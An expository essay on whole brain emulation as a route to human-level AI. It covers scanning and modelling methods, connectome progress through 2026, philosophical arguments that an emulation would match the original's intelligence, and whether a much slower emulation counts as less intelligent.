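# Whole brain emulation as a route to AI: human-level ability at less than human speed

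## What a whole brain emulation is and how one would be made

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way to make an artificial mind by copying a natural one. Engineers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model. If the copy were faithful enough, it would behave much as the original brain did and have the same abilities. Popular writers call the idea "mind uploading". Nobody has managed it for any animal, though rough working models of worm and fly nervous systems exist.

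Most technical discussion starts from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that drew on a 2007 workshop to set out what such a project would need. Researchers in the field still call it the Roadmap, after its subtitle. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the progress since then.

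An unusual advantage of emulation as a route to AI is that nobody has to explain intelligence first. The builders need to know the brain's parts, how those parts connect, and the local rules by which each part changes over time. The copy should then be intelligent, if some assumptions about physics, computation and the brain hold.

### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run software written for another, such as an old games console. It reproduces what the console's processor and memory do at each step, but not the electronics underneath. Sandberg and Bostrom applied the term to brains and distinguished it from "simulation", which mimics a system's outward results. An emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce those results, at some chosen level of description. They count an emulation as successful if it produces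 the same behaviour and results as the original, "possibly with a speed difference".

A footnote in the Roadmap puts this formally. Let a brain have a state x(t), receive inputs I and produce outputs O, so that

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with state X and rules F and G, simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, for the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the brain if F is also the same as the brain's rule f after a one-to-one relabeling of the states.

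The variable t counts steps in the brain's history. The equations don't include the time the computer takes to compute each step, so a machine that needs a thousand seconds to produce one second of brain activity satisfies them as well as one that runs as fast as a living brain. The slowdown factor, k, is the number of seconds of outside time the computer needs for one second of subjective time, the time that passes inside the emulation. At k = 1 the emulation runs in real time, and at k = 1,000 it runs a thousand times slower than a person.

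The definition is too demanding if taken strictly, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that two runs with slightly different starting points drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that met this standard might not say exactly what the original would have said on a given occasion, but it would say something the original might have said.

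Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible one. An emulation of the diarist would either retrieve the memory from its trace in the copied brain or report that there was none. The diary cannot replace a brain scan because it holds far less information than the diarist's brain, and many different brains could have produced the same pages.

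Even specialists use the term "brain simulator" inconsistently. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, told the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation in Seattle, that large language models are "in a sense" brain simulators, since they replicate some human behaviour on a different architecture. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay for general readers, he gives the same reason for saying they are not brain simulators. In both cases, he distinguishes these models from emulations.

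### What there is to copy

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. A neuron gathers electrical input through its branches. When the input is strong enough, the neuron fires a spike, a brief pulse of voltage that travels down its output fibre, the axon. The axon usually meets another neuron at a synapse, where the spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a brain and the synapses between them.

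Plasticity and neuromodulation also shape what the wiring does. A brain learns through plasticity, in which connections between neurons strengthen or weaken with use and some grow or disappear. A model without plasticity could react to the world but could not form lasting new memories. In neuromodulation, slower chemical signals such as dopamine change how whole circuits respond, so the same wiring behaves differently in different brain states.

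Modellers can represent a neuron in more or less detail. A point neuron model ignores the cell's shape, sums its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. A compartment model divides the cell into many small segments, each with its own voltage and currents of ions (charged atoms) through the membrane.

Zanichelli and colleagues use these ingredients to place models on a scale from simulation to emulation. Models at the simulation end have invented wiring, one type of neuron and fixed connections. Models at the emulation end have a complete and verified connectome, diverse cell types, neurons divided into compartments, connections that grow and vanish, and several neuromodulators that influence one another. They also reserve "whole brain" for models that include at least 90% of the brain's neurons. A model with the right ingredients is still only a candidate for emulation, and experimenters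 have to measure its fidelity, or how closely it matches the living brain, separately.

### From tissue to running model

The Roadmap divides the work into scanning the brain, translating the images into a model, and running the model.

Scanning begins with a dead brain. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals to preserve its structure, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. The thinnest axons, and the necks that join some synapses to their neurons, can be 50 nanometres wide or less, so the images have to resolve details of about 5 nanometres. An alternative, expansion microscopy, uses a polymer to swell the tissue to as much as twenty times its original size, so that the connections are visible under an ordinary light microscope.

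Electron microscopy shows the shape of neurons well but reveals little about which transmitter a neuron releases, which receptors sit at a synapse or how ion channels are distributed. These determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a cell fires. Partly for that reason, Zanichelli and colleagues treat recording living brains as a separate capability, alongside mapping and modelling. Researchers record either with implanted electrodes, which detect individual spikes from up to a few thousand cells, or with fluorescent proteins that light up in active neurons, which cover many more cells but show the timing less precisely.

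Translation turns the pictures into numbers. Software aligns the slices, corrects distortions, fills gaps left by missing slices, and follows each neuron through the stack. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes one widely used method, which starts from a single pixel and finds every other pixel that belongs to the same object. Human proofreaders then fix errors where the software has split one neuron in two or fused two into one. The next steps are to identify synapses and cell types, and then to determine the values in each neuron's equations, such as the strength of a synapse or the time a cell needs to recover after firing. According to Schons, a single model neuron with a few synapses has at least hundreds of these parameters, and detailed models often have millions.

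If modellers have recordings of the real neurons, they adjust the parameters until the model neurons fire the same way. Otherwise they must infer the parameters from anatomy, which leaves many of them undetermined. Most parameters for a human brain would have to be inferred this way, because comprehensive recording looks infeasible. Since nobody yet knows how to infer function reliably from structure, even a perfect scan could produce a poor emulation.

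Running the model means storing the state of every neuron and synapse and updating all of them in small time steps. The Roadmap adds a simulated body and environment, because a brain needs something to sense and something to move. The body could also be a robot, but a robot has to keep up with physical events, whereas a virtual world can be slowed to match a slow emulation. Having a body lets experimenters compare the model's behaviour with the original animal's, in addition to checking its neural activity against recordings not used to fit the model. A mismatch points to missing data or a wrong modelling choice, and the cycle starts again.

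### How good the copy has to be

Sandberg and Bostrom rank possible results by success level, from an inventory of parts to the survival of a person.

| Success level | Name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of the whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | A combination of scan and parts list that maps the brain's low-level objects |
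| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with basic brain-like activity, such as deep sleep or a waking state |
| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of typical human behaviour and learning capacity |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity closer to the original brain's than to any other's, with most memories and skills intact |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a social role, for example to do all the tasks of an ordinary job |
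| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being the original person, or a surviving continuation of that person |

Success levels 1 and 2 are collections of data, which Sandberg and Bostrom do not count as emulations. The claim that an emulation would be a human-level AI applies from level 4 upward. A level 4 copy, called a generic emulation, could learn whatever people can learn but would have nobody's memories or training, so its owners would have to educate it. Although every scan is of a particular person, this could happen if the copying preserved the brain's general machinery but lost the fine differences between synapses that hold what that person knows.

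Getting a working physicist or lawyer straight from the scan requires success level 5. Doing a job is success level 6a, but it may not require level 5, because many jobs do not call for a copy of a particular person. A generic emulation with enough schooling might do them. Speed also matters at level 6a, because a social role usually comes with deadlines and colleagues. The criteria for levels 4 and 5 concern what the emulation does and learns, and set no time limit. An emulation at k = 1,000 might therefore fully meet the level 5 criterion and still be too slow to work as a receptionist.

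A claim about ability does not require answers to questions about consciousness (level 6b) or personal identity (level 6c). Sandberg and Bostrom note that emulation up to and including level 6a does not appear to depend on strong metaphysical assumptions. They still confine their analysis to levels 1 to 5, because they consider all of level 6 poorly understood and hard to turn into tests.

### How much detail the model needs

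A separate list in the Roadmap, adapted from one by the neuroscientist John Fiala, ranks models by how finely they represent the brain. From level 4 onward, each level includes what the previous one contains and adds more detail.

| Level of detail | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Regions as functional modules, with the links between them |
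| 3 | Analog network population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual firing and changing synaptic states |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages, in compartment models |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and the chemicals of metabolism |
| 7 | Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene activity |
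| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins assemble into larger units |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those units sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Positions of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Each step down the list requires less understanding of the mind but more computing power. A model at detail level 1 would take little computing power to run, but its builders would have to know what each part of the mind computes. A model of individual molecules would require little knowledge beyond well-understood mechanics, but it would need an amount of computing power that may never exist. The choice of level therefore strongly affects how slow an emulation would be.

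An informal poll at the 2007 workshop produced a rough consensus on detail levels 4 to 6 and a scanning resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Two participants hoped that coarser models would be enough. Two others thought that levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first, but that mature emulations could mostly run at level 4 or 5. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum needed to capture an individual brain, and that level 6 or finer would probably be necessary to capture everything ion channels and proteins contribute to the brain's computing. Sandberg and Bostrom also expected early emulations to need more detail than later ones, because nobody would yet know what could safely be left out.

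The poll deserves modest weight because the Roadmap names only thirteen participants, and they had no emulation of any animal to check their opinions against. Zanichelli and colleagues still list which biological details matter as a central, unresolved question. Their scale puts compartment models (detail level 5) at the emulation end, and that level is within the range the workshop favoured.

### How far scanning had come by 2026

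Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. The first, published in 1986, covered the 302 neurons of a nematode worm. A connectome of a fruit fly larva's brain followed in 2023, with 3,016 neurons and 548,000 synapses (Live Science, *1st complete map of an insect's brain contains 3,016 neurons*), and one of an adult female fly's brain in 2024, with about 140,000 neurons. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues listed a reconstruction of another female fly's brain and nerve cord together as still in progress. The team behind it published in June 2026, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*.

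The largest finished map, of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, was published in *Cell* in September 2026. It contains about 166,700 neurons and 125 million connections. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement by MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that co-led the work. A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons. At the same labour per neuron, mapping one would take more than 20 million person-years, not counting the extra work required because human neurons are larger.

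The larval zebrafish is likely to be the first vertebrate with a finished map. Petkova, Herrera and colleagues (2025), in *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection*, presented a scan with more than 180,000 cell bodies marked out and chemical labels that distinguish neurons that excite their targets from those that inhibit them. Januszewski and Jain describe another dataset, still preliminary, that combines whole-brain activity and wiring from the same fish. Modellers need such paired data to learn how structure relates to function, but it is very rare. No experiment has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. The best recordings cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the nervous system in the worm, mostly at rates too slow to catch individual spikes.

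The largest piece of mammalian brain mapped so far is about a cubic millimetre. In 1979 Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, gave "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimeter of brain tissue" as an example of the impossible (Princeton Engineering). A map of this size from the mouse visual cortex now has around 120,000 neurons and more than half a billion synapses, along with recordings of activity made while the same mouse watched video clips (Princeton University, 2025). Software detected the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. E11 Bio (2025), a non-profit that develops mapping tools, says that tracing about 1,500 of the neurons thoroughly took over a million manual corrections, and that a whole mouse brain is roughly 500 times as large as the mapped piece.

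The human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, taken from the temporal cortex, and is less than a millionth of the brain. ScienceBlog's *Harvard and Google Collaborate to Create Largest 3D Map of Human Brain* reports that it holds 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, and that the images fill 1,400 terabytes. Proofreaders have completed 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. According to the Harvard Gazette (2024), the tissue came from a patient with epilepsy, and the team cannot tell whether some odd whorls of axons in it are a sign of disease or merely rare. Anyone who copied a single brain would have the same trouble telling its defects from normal variation.

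Estimates of the cost and time needed to map a whole mouse connectome have fallen steeply. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research foundation, estimated that human proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion and that the whole project would take up to 17 years. Schons now projects that it could be done for about $100 million in five years, thanks to expansion microscopy, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and AI that does most of the proofreading. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain by any method. Imaging a human brain at 10 nanometres would produce more than 2 zettabytes of data, about two thousand times as much as for a mouse brain, which is why the Allen Institute considers electron microscopy of a whole human brain impossible.

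## Why an emulated brain could be as intelligent as the original

The argument that an emulated brain would be intelligent starts from physics. If a brain's behaviour follows from what its parts do, and a computer can calculate what the parts do, then a computer can calculate the behaviour, including the behaviour that leads people to call someone intelligent. The argument is about a finished emulation, so the obstacles to scanning a human brain don't affect it.

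Sandberg and Bostrom list the assumptions behind this reasoning and treat them as claims that could turn out to be false. Four of them carry the argument in principle:

1. Computability: a computer can compute brain activity, or the parts it cannot compute make no difference to behaviour.
2. Scale separation: somewhere between atoms and whole brain regions there is a level of detail below which modellers can leave things out without changing what the brain does.
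3. Component tractability: researchers can understand the parts at that level well enough to model them accurately.
4. Brain-centredness: accurate behaviour requires a model of the brain and some of the body, but not the whole body.

If all four hold, a model that follows the brain's update rules and starts from the brain's state will behave as the brain would have, so it will have the same abilities.

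### Chalmers's emulation argument

A shorter version comes from the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, where "AI" means artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. It runs as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

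"Before long" means within centuries, and the things that might prevent it include disasters, lack of interest and deliberate bans.

By "machine", Chalmers means a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways, as the parts of every other organ seem to. In *Brains beyond computers*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette (2026) rejects the claim that the brain is a machine, but he uses the word to mean an artifact made for a purpose. Chalmers could agree that nobody designed the brain and still keep his premise. Brette raises a harder problem in *The Brain, in Theory*, where he describes the brain as a self-organised, developing community of living entities. Cells grow and die, so the update rules have to cover changes in the parts as well as in their activity. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that a model meant to run for only a few days could ignore the birth of new neurons, which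 takes more than a week. Over longer periods, it would need rules for how branches and synapses grow and retract. Those rules would be harder to write, but growth is still a lawful process.

Chalmers supports the second premise by claiming that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that doing so is one way to emulate any machine. His argument doesn't depend on scale separation, because the simulation could in principle model every particle. But we can learn little from it about any computer that engineers could build.

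The third premise is nearly true by definition. Chalmers counts a model as an emulation if it reproduces approximate patterns of behaviour, and for this argument, he measures intelligence only by behaviour and dispositions to behave. Anyone who accepts both stipulations can hardly deny that an emulated human would be a human-level AI. He also notes that once a copy is accurate, copying the brain more closely does not make it more intelligent. Emulation alone is therefore not clearly a route to anything more intelligent than people.

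### Why the argument holds at any speed

The argument does not depend on the computer's speed. In the formal definition given earlier, the rule f determines the next state from only the current state x(t) and the input I(t), and the rule g determines the output from only the state.

Let X(t) be the emulation's state, and suppose for now that the copy is perfect, so it has the same f and g and starts with X(0) = x(0). If both systems receive the same inputs, then X(1) = f(I(0), X(0)) = f(I(0), x(0)) = x(1), so their states still match after one step. The same reasoning applies to every later step. Since the states always match, the outputs do too, and the emulation gives the same answers to the same questions.

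This derivation does not depend on how long a step takes. Suppose a person thinks for ten seconds before answering a question. At a slowdown factor of k = 1,000, the emulation needs 10,000 seconds of outside time, or about two and three-quarter hours, to reach the same answer through the same sequence of states. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) notes that models of digital computation count steps and do not include physical time.

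An emulation that runs a thousand times slower than a brain needs its inputs slowed to match. If someone asked it a five-second question at normal speed, the question would pass in five milliseconds of subjective time, and the emulation could not make out a word. An operator would have to slow a recording of the question a thousandfold or present it in a virtual world that runs at the emulation's pace. Chalmers assumes that slowness does not make such a mind less intelligent, since he treats speed and intelligence as conceptually independent.

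### Chaos and the brain's own noise

No real copy would be perfect, so the definition allows tolerances. The model may start slightly off, with X(0) = x(0) + ε₂, as long as the gap between X(t) and x(t) stays below some bound ε₁. Chaos soon pushes the gap past that bound. If a small difference doubles every hundredth of a second, a starting error of one part in a billion reaches full size after thirty doublings, or three-tenths of a second. Measuring the starting state twice as precisely would delay this by only a hundredth of a second.

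A living brain couldn't meet so strict a standard either. Its synapses sometimes fail to release their transmitter, and heat jostles its ions and molecules. If a person could answer the same algebra question twice from the same starting state, the two trains of thought would soon differ in detail, but the person would be equally good at algebra both times. So Sandberg and Bostrom's looser criterion, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's noise, is enough for a claim about ability.

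The philosopher Corry Shores argues in *Misbehaving Machines* (2011) that even a copy of a specific person's mind would develop differently from the original over time. This is very likely true, and it may matter to someone who hopes to survive as an emulation, but it is no reason to think the copy would be less intelligent.

The direction of errors matters as well as their size. Random noise pushes in both directions and largely averages out over many synapses. But if a modelling mistake makes every inhibitory synapse slightly too weak, the errors all push the same way and could add up to a large change, even though each is smaller than the noise at a single synapse. Meeting the criterion therefore protects ability only if the model's errors are unsystematic as well as small. Larger errors would alter the emulation's abilities, which a later section examines.

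Some critics object that computers are deterministic while brains are partly random. Modellers can add noise from a random number generator, or from a physical source if they distrust the generator. The objection holds only if the apparent noise in the brain contains a pattern that the brain uses, and Sandberg and Bostrom found no evidence of one.

### Whether a computer can compute what a brain does

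The computability assumption depends on the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can compute anything a physical system can. According to *Toward a formal theory for computing machines*, a Turing machine can simulate every physical system whose defining equations we know. Nobody has proved the thesis, and there are several arguments that brains are an exception.

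J. R. Lucas and later Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem that the human mind can do things no computer can. No consistent formal system above a certain strength can prove its own consistency, yet insightful people can see that many such systems are consistent. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms*, similarly complains that mathematicians deliberately made computability theory narrower than cognition. Her examples include mathematicians' own production of proofs that lie outside the logic of computers.

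Neither argument applies to an emulation, because an emulation's rules describe voltages and synapses. Gödel's theorem limits what can be proved from a set of axioms. If an emulated mathematician became convinced that a system was consistent, she would do so as the original did, through insight, analogy and sometimes error, rather than by deriving it from axioms about her neurons. To rule out emulation, a critic would have to show that no computer can calculate the physical events behind the insight, and the theorem does not address that.

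Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and he and Stuart Hameroff locate them in microtubules, the protein tubes that help give cells their shape. Sandberg and Bostrom cite estimates that quantum states in ions and microtubules would break down within 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹³ seconds, about ten orders of magnitude too fast to affect neural activity. Defenders reply that some mechanism might protect the states for longer. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom knew of no evidence for quantum effects in the brain beyond ordinary chemistry, and of no brain function that classical computation seemed unable to explain.

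The quantum accounts, if right, could rule out emulating a brain on a classical computer. A brain has roughly 10¹⁶ microtubules. If each held one quantum bit and all of them worked as a single system, the computer would have to keep track of about 2 to the power of 10¹⁶ values, which is physically impossible. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build artificial systems that use the same quantum processes. This would preserve his conclusion that there will be AI, but it would not make emulation possible on classical computers.

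Another objection is that the no-cloning theorem rules out an exact copy of an unknown quantum state. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) explores the idea that this limits how well anyone could predict a particular brain. If so, an emulation might never make all the same choices as the original. It could still meet the noise criterion, unless the brain's abilities depended on the uncopied details.

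A more common doubt is that brains are analog, with quantities that vary continuously, while computers are digital. As Campero and colleagues report, the mathematicians Pour-El and Richards showed that some differential equations have solutions that no discrete computer can compute, although an analog device could. No one knows whether brains compute anything of this sort. To do so, they would need quantities that stay meaningful to unlimited precision, which is implausible in living tissue because of noise.

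We can estimate the precision a model needs from the noise in recordings of brain tissue. A digital number with M bits represents a signal with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 log₁₀(2ᴹ) decibels, or six decibels per bit. Sandberg and Bostrom note that electrical recordings from brain tissue commonly show fluctuations of millivolts against a background noise of tens of microvolts. A ratio of a hundred to one is 40 decibels, which seven bits would cover. Individual variables inside a neuron may need more precision than these recordings do, but computers routinely use 32 or 64 bits, which leaves a wide margin.

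The hypercomputation view, that brains can compute things no Turing machine can, would be hard to refute outright because an uncomputable process might be difficult to detect. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that if emulations kept failing for no other apparent reason, that would be some evidence for hypercomputation.

### Whether there is a level at which detail can stop

Scale separation is the more vulnerable assumption. In a laser, many atoms interact with an oscillating field, but physicists can predict how the beam's patterns of light grow and decay without following the atoms. Similarly, engineers can describe a computer's logic without tracking its electric currents. Turbulent fluid has no such separation, so predicting its large-scale motion in detail requires simulating the small scales too. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains resemble turbulence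 in this respect.

In one experiment, stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's sensory decisions. This is evidence against models that replace groups of neurons with averages, but not against models that include every neuron, because those would include the one that influenced the decision. A model with every neuron could still leave out molecular details that matter, though. Some processes inside a synapse involve so few molecules that chance encounters decide the outcome. If a few molecules can change what a neuron does, and one neuron can change a decision, then a few molecules can change a decision.

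Whether this amplification matters depends on what the molecules contribute. If they only add randomness, a model can draw random numbers with the same statistics, and its decisions will be as good as the brain's. If their states store something that the brain later uses, such as a trace of recent learning, a model that leaves them out will lose an ability. Neuroscientists therefore have to find out case by case which molecular details carry information.

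Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru made a more general case against scale separation in a December 2025 paper, which SciTechDaily's *The Brain’s Strange Way of Computing Could Explain Consciousness* describes. Milinkovic argues in a 2026 article for Research in Estonia that computation in the brain is "scale-inseparable". Engineers design computers so that software is separate from hardware, but there was no reason for brains to evolve this separation. He adds that brain computation is hybrid, because discrete spikes arise from continuous changes in voltage and chemistry and also alter those changes.

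The brain's hybrid character is a minor problem, because compartment models already combine spikes with continuous voltages and currents. The missing interface between levels is more serious, because it undercuts the analogy with computer emulators, which work because engineers made the hardware's details irrelevant to the software. But a brain emulation doesn't need a perfectly clean interface. It can include influences that run both ways between levels, as long as what it leaves out has effects smaller than the noise. Milinkovic and Aru give a good reason to expect that the cut-off lies at a finer level of detail than a neuron's spikes, but they have not shown that no cut-off exists.

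Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several places where the cut-off might lie. Modellers might replace the chemistry of a synapse with a simpler rule for its effect on signals, or replace individual molecules with concentrations. As a last resort, they could model the brain as a system of atoms. The argument still holds in principle at each finer level, but the emulation requires more computation.

### Finding the rules and the starting state

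Component tractability faces an objection that Alan Turing raised in 1950. *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager* (Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues, 2017) recounts how he wrote a short program for the Manchester computer that took in one number and returned another. He bet that nobody could work out the program from its inputs and outputs in less than a thousand years. A brain has tens of thousands of inputs and performs far more complicated calculations, so working out its rules from behaviour looks hopeless.

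Emulation avoids much of this difficulty because its builders look inside the brain. Thwaites and colleagues agree that measuring voltages inside the Manchester machine would have narrowed the search, but they remain pessimistic, partly because nobody has good equations for things like face recognition or language comprehension. An emulation instead needs equations for neurons and synapses, and face recognition should follow from those without anyone having described it. Thwaites and colleagues conclude that describing the brain mathematically is time-consuming, not that it is impossible.

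Some philosophers doubt that the brain's higher levels would follow from the lower ones. Shores cites Todd Feinberg's view that all layers of the brain work together and none rises above the rest. If so, Shores argues, builders may need to understand the higher levels before they can copy the lower ones. But a complete set of local rules already includes every layer's influence on the others, because that influence travels through synapses and chemicals. If synchronised rhythms across the brain matter for thought, a correct model of the neurons will produce them. The objection would succeed only if the whole brain affected its parts in a way that the parts' own rules did not capture.

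Turing's problem remains in practice. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that recordings of a working brain often fit many different settings of a model, so experimenters also have to disturb neurons and watch what follows. The list of the brain's components is also incomplete. In 2008 researchers knew about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, and expected to find perhaps 50 more. Sandberg and Bostrom informally estimated which complications an emulation would have to include and how much trouble each would cause.

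| Complication | Would an emulation need it? | Difficulty if so |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term changes in synapses | Very likely | Minor |
| Transmitters, modulators and ion channels not yet discovered | Very likely | Minor |
| Spinal cord | Likely | Minor |
| Signals that diffuse through the fluid between cells | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| Body chemistry | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| New neurons and remodelled connections | Somewhat likely | Medium |
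| Glia, the brain's non-neuronal support cells | Possible | Minor |
| Electrical effects between neighbouring neurons | Possible | Medium |
| The brain's activity at the moment of scanning | Very unlikely | Profound |
| Quantum computation | Very unlikely | Profound |
| Analog computation | Very unlikely | Profound |
| True randomness | Very unlikely | Medium to profound |

The estimates are convenient for emulation, since every complication rated likely is also rated manageable, and nearly all the profound ones are rated very unlikely. Some of the "minor" ratings look optimistic. Elsewhere in the report, Sandberg and Bostrom call it "a sizeable challenge" to build quantitative models of how neuromodulators interact. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues found that most brain models still left out neuromodulation, and that sensors existed for only a small fraction of the signals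 involved.

The formal argument assumes that the copy begins in the original's state, but a scan of dead tissue records structure and misses whatever the brain held only as ongoing activity, such as a telephone number kept briefly in mind. People have recovered from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity stopped for a time, and they were still themselves. An emulation would therefore probably lose its memory of the period just before the scan but keep its other memories and skills.

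### How much of the body it needs

An emulated brain without a simulated body would not stay intelligent for long. Sandberg and Bostrom cite research in which people deprived of sensation or movement developed intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days. The body can be crude, though, as long as the signals to and from it make sense to the brain.

Scanning only the brain would also lose what the spinal cord has learned about standing and walking. The emulation might have to adapt to a generic cord, which could take months of subjective time, with its simulated body close to paralysed at first. This would be a serious inconvenience, but people with spinal injuries don't become less intelligent. Copying the original cord as well would add little work, since it has only about 13.5 million neurons. The emulation would also need a model of body chemistry, with perhaps 2,000 to 2,500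 compounds whose levels mostly change no faster than once a second.

According to Campero and colleagues, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that consciousness depends on chaotic coupling between brain, body and environment, and that digital computers can only approximate the equations for such coupling. Applied to intelligence, this is the problem of chaos again in a larger system, and the same answer applies. Living bodies are noisy and their surroundings change from day to day, so a brain has to be able to think under varying conditions. The simulated body and world therefore only have to respond plausibly, which an approximation can do.

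### Feasibility and consciousness

Even if every assumption holds, a computable emulation may not be feasible, because a Turing machine has unlimited memory and time and real computers do not. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore also need to assume that a practical computer can run the model at the level of detail where scale separation holds. The argument so far places no upper limit on k, so it would allow an emulation that took longer than the age of the universe to finish a sentence. We can tell whether a useful emulation is possible only by estimating how much computation it needs, which a later section covers.

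The argument also leaves open whether an emulation would be conscious. John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a system could duplicate human behaviour and still have no mind. Chalmers disagrees, but his emulation argument does not depend on who is right, because he measures intelligence by behaviour. *Replication Ethics* (2017) similarly says that a working emulation need not be conscious unless functionalism is true. Functionalism is the view that the right functional organisation is enough for a mind. Its critics often point to metabolism and the regulation of a living body. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* accepts that a simulated process differs physically from a biological one, but argues that this difference alone does not show that biology is necessary for consciousness.

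Slowness also raises a question about experience. Derek Shiller, one of Campero's co-authors, asks what happens if someone pauses a computation in the middle of an experience and leaves it paused for a thousand years. The experience might stretch across the gap, or the subject might feel nothing during it. The emulation would give the same answers either way, because the pause adds no steps to the computation.

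## Whether a slow mind is a less intelligent one

At k = 1,000, a perfect emulation would reach the same answers as its original but take a thousand times as long over each. Whether that makes it less intelligent depends on whether "intelligence" means what a mind can work out with no time limit or what it can work out before a deadline.

### Timed and untimed tests

Psychologists who measure mental ability distinguish power tests from speed tests. A power test has questions of rising difficulty and a generous time limit or none, so the score depends on how hard a problem the person can solve. A speed test has questions that almost anyone would eventually get right, such as marking every matching symbol on a page, and the score is the number finished in a couple of minutes. Most school exams mix the two. When a school gives a dyslexic pupil extra time, it assumes the exam is meant to measure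 what the pupil knows, and that slow reading would hide that knowledge.

Suppose a person needs two minutes for each of 60 reasoning problems and gets 50 of them right. An emulation of that person at k = 1,000 should also get about 50 right, after two hours of subjective time and 83 days of outside time. If the examiner stops the test after 40 minutes, the person has finished 20 problems, but the emulation has had only 2.4 seconds of subjective time and is still reading the first question.

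IQ tests do not settle whether a slow mind is less intelligent. The Wechsler scales, which are among the most widely used, include timed tasks and count them towards overall IQ, so a slow emulation would do very badly on those tasks. One reason to include them is that people who are quick at simple things tend to be somewhat better at hard ones.

That correlation among people gives little reason to expect a slow emulation to reason badly. Slowness can itself impair a person's reasoning. Someone who reads slowly but forgets at the usual rate may forget the start of a long sentence before reaching the end. A slow computer slows the emulation's forgetting as much as its reading, so the emulation remembers as much of the sentence as the person it was copied from would.

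### Speed and quality

Nick Bostrom, co-author of the Roadmap, distinguishes speed from quality in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises him as saying that a speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster, while a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice and need not be faster at the work humans can do. He explains quality by comparing humans with other animals.

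His simplest example of a speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage in which an emulation running ten thousand times faster than a brain writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The speed doesn't improve the thesis, which a good student could have written in a few years. An emulation running a thousand times slower than a brain (k = 1,000) would need 4,000 years to write a thesis that takes a person four, but the thesis would be just as good.

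Speed is easy to measure because k is a ratio of two times, but nobody has a comparable unit for quality. *Superintelligence 5* notes that it isn't obvious what it would mean to multiply qualitative intelligence by some factor, and suggests developing a measure of general intelligence that separates quality from speed as a research project. For now, the definitions treat the two as separate requirements. In *Quality superintelligence*, Pablo and Leo follow Bostrom in requiring a quality superintelligence to be "at least as fast as the typical human mind" as well as much more intelligent. The speed requirement would be redundant if quality already included speed.

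The best-known thought experiment on the subject appears in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge used the name "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that merely thinks fast, and argued that strong superhumanity would take more than speed. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running enormously faster, and wondered whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would give it the insight of a human. He clearly expected that it would not, though he allowed that a cleverly rewired dog mind might be different.

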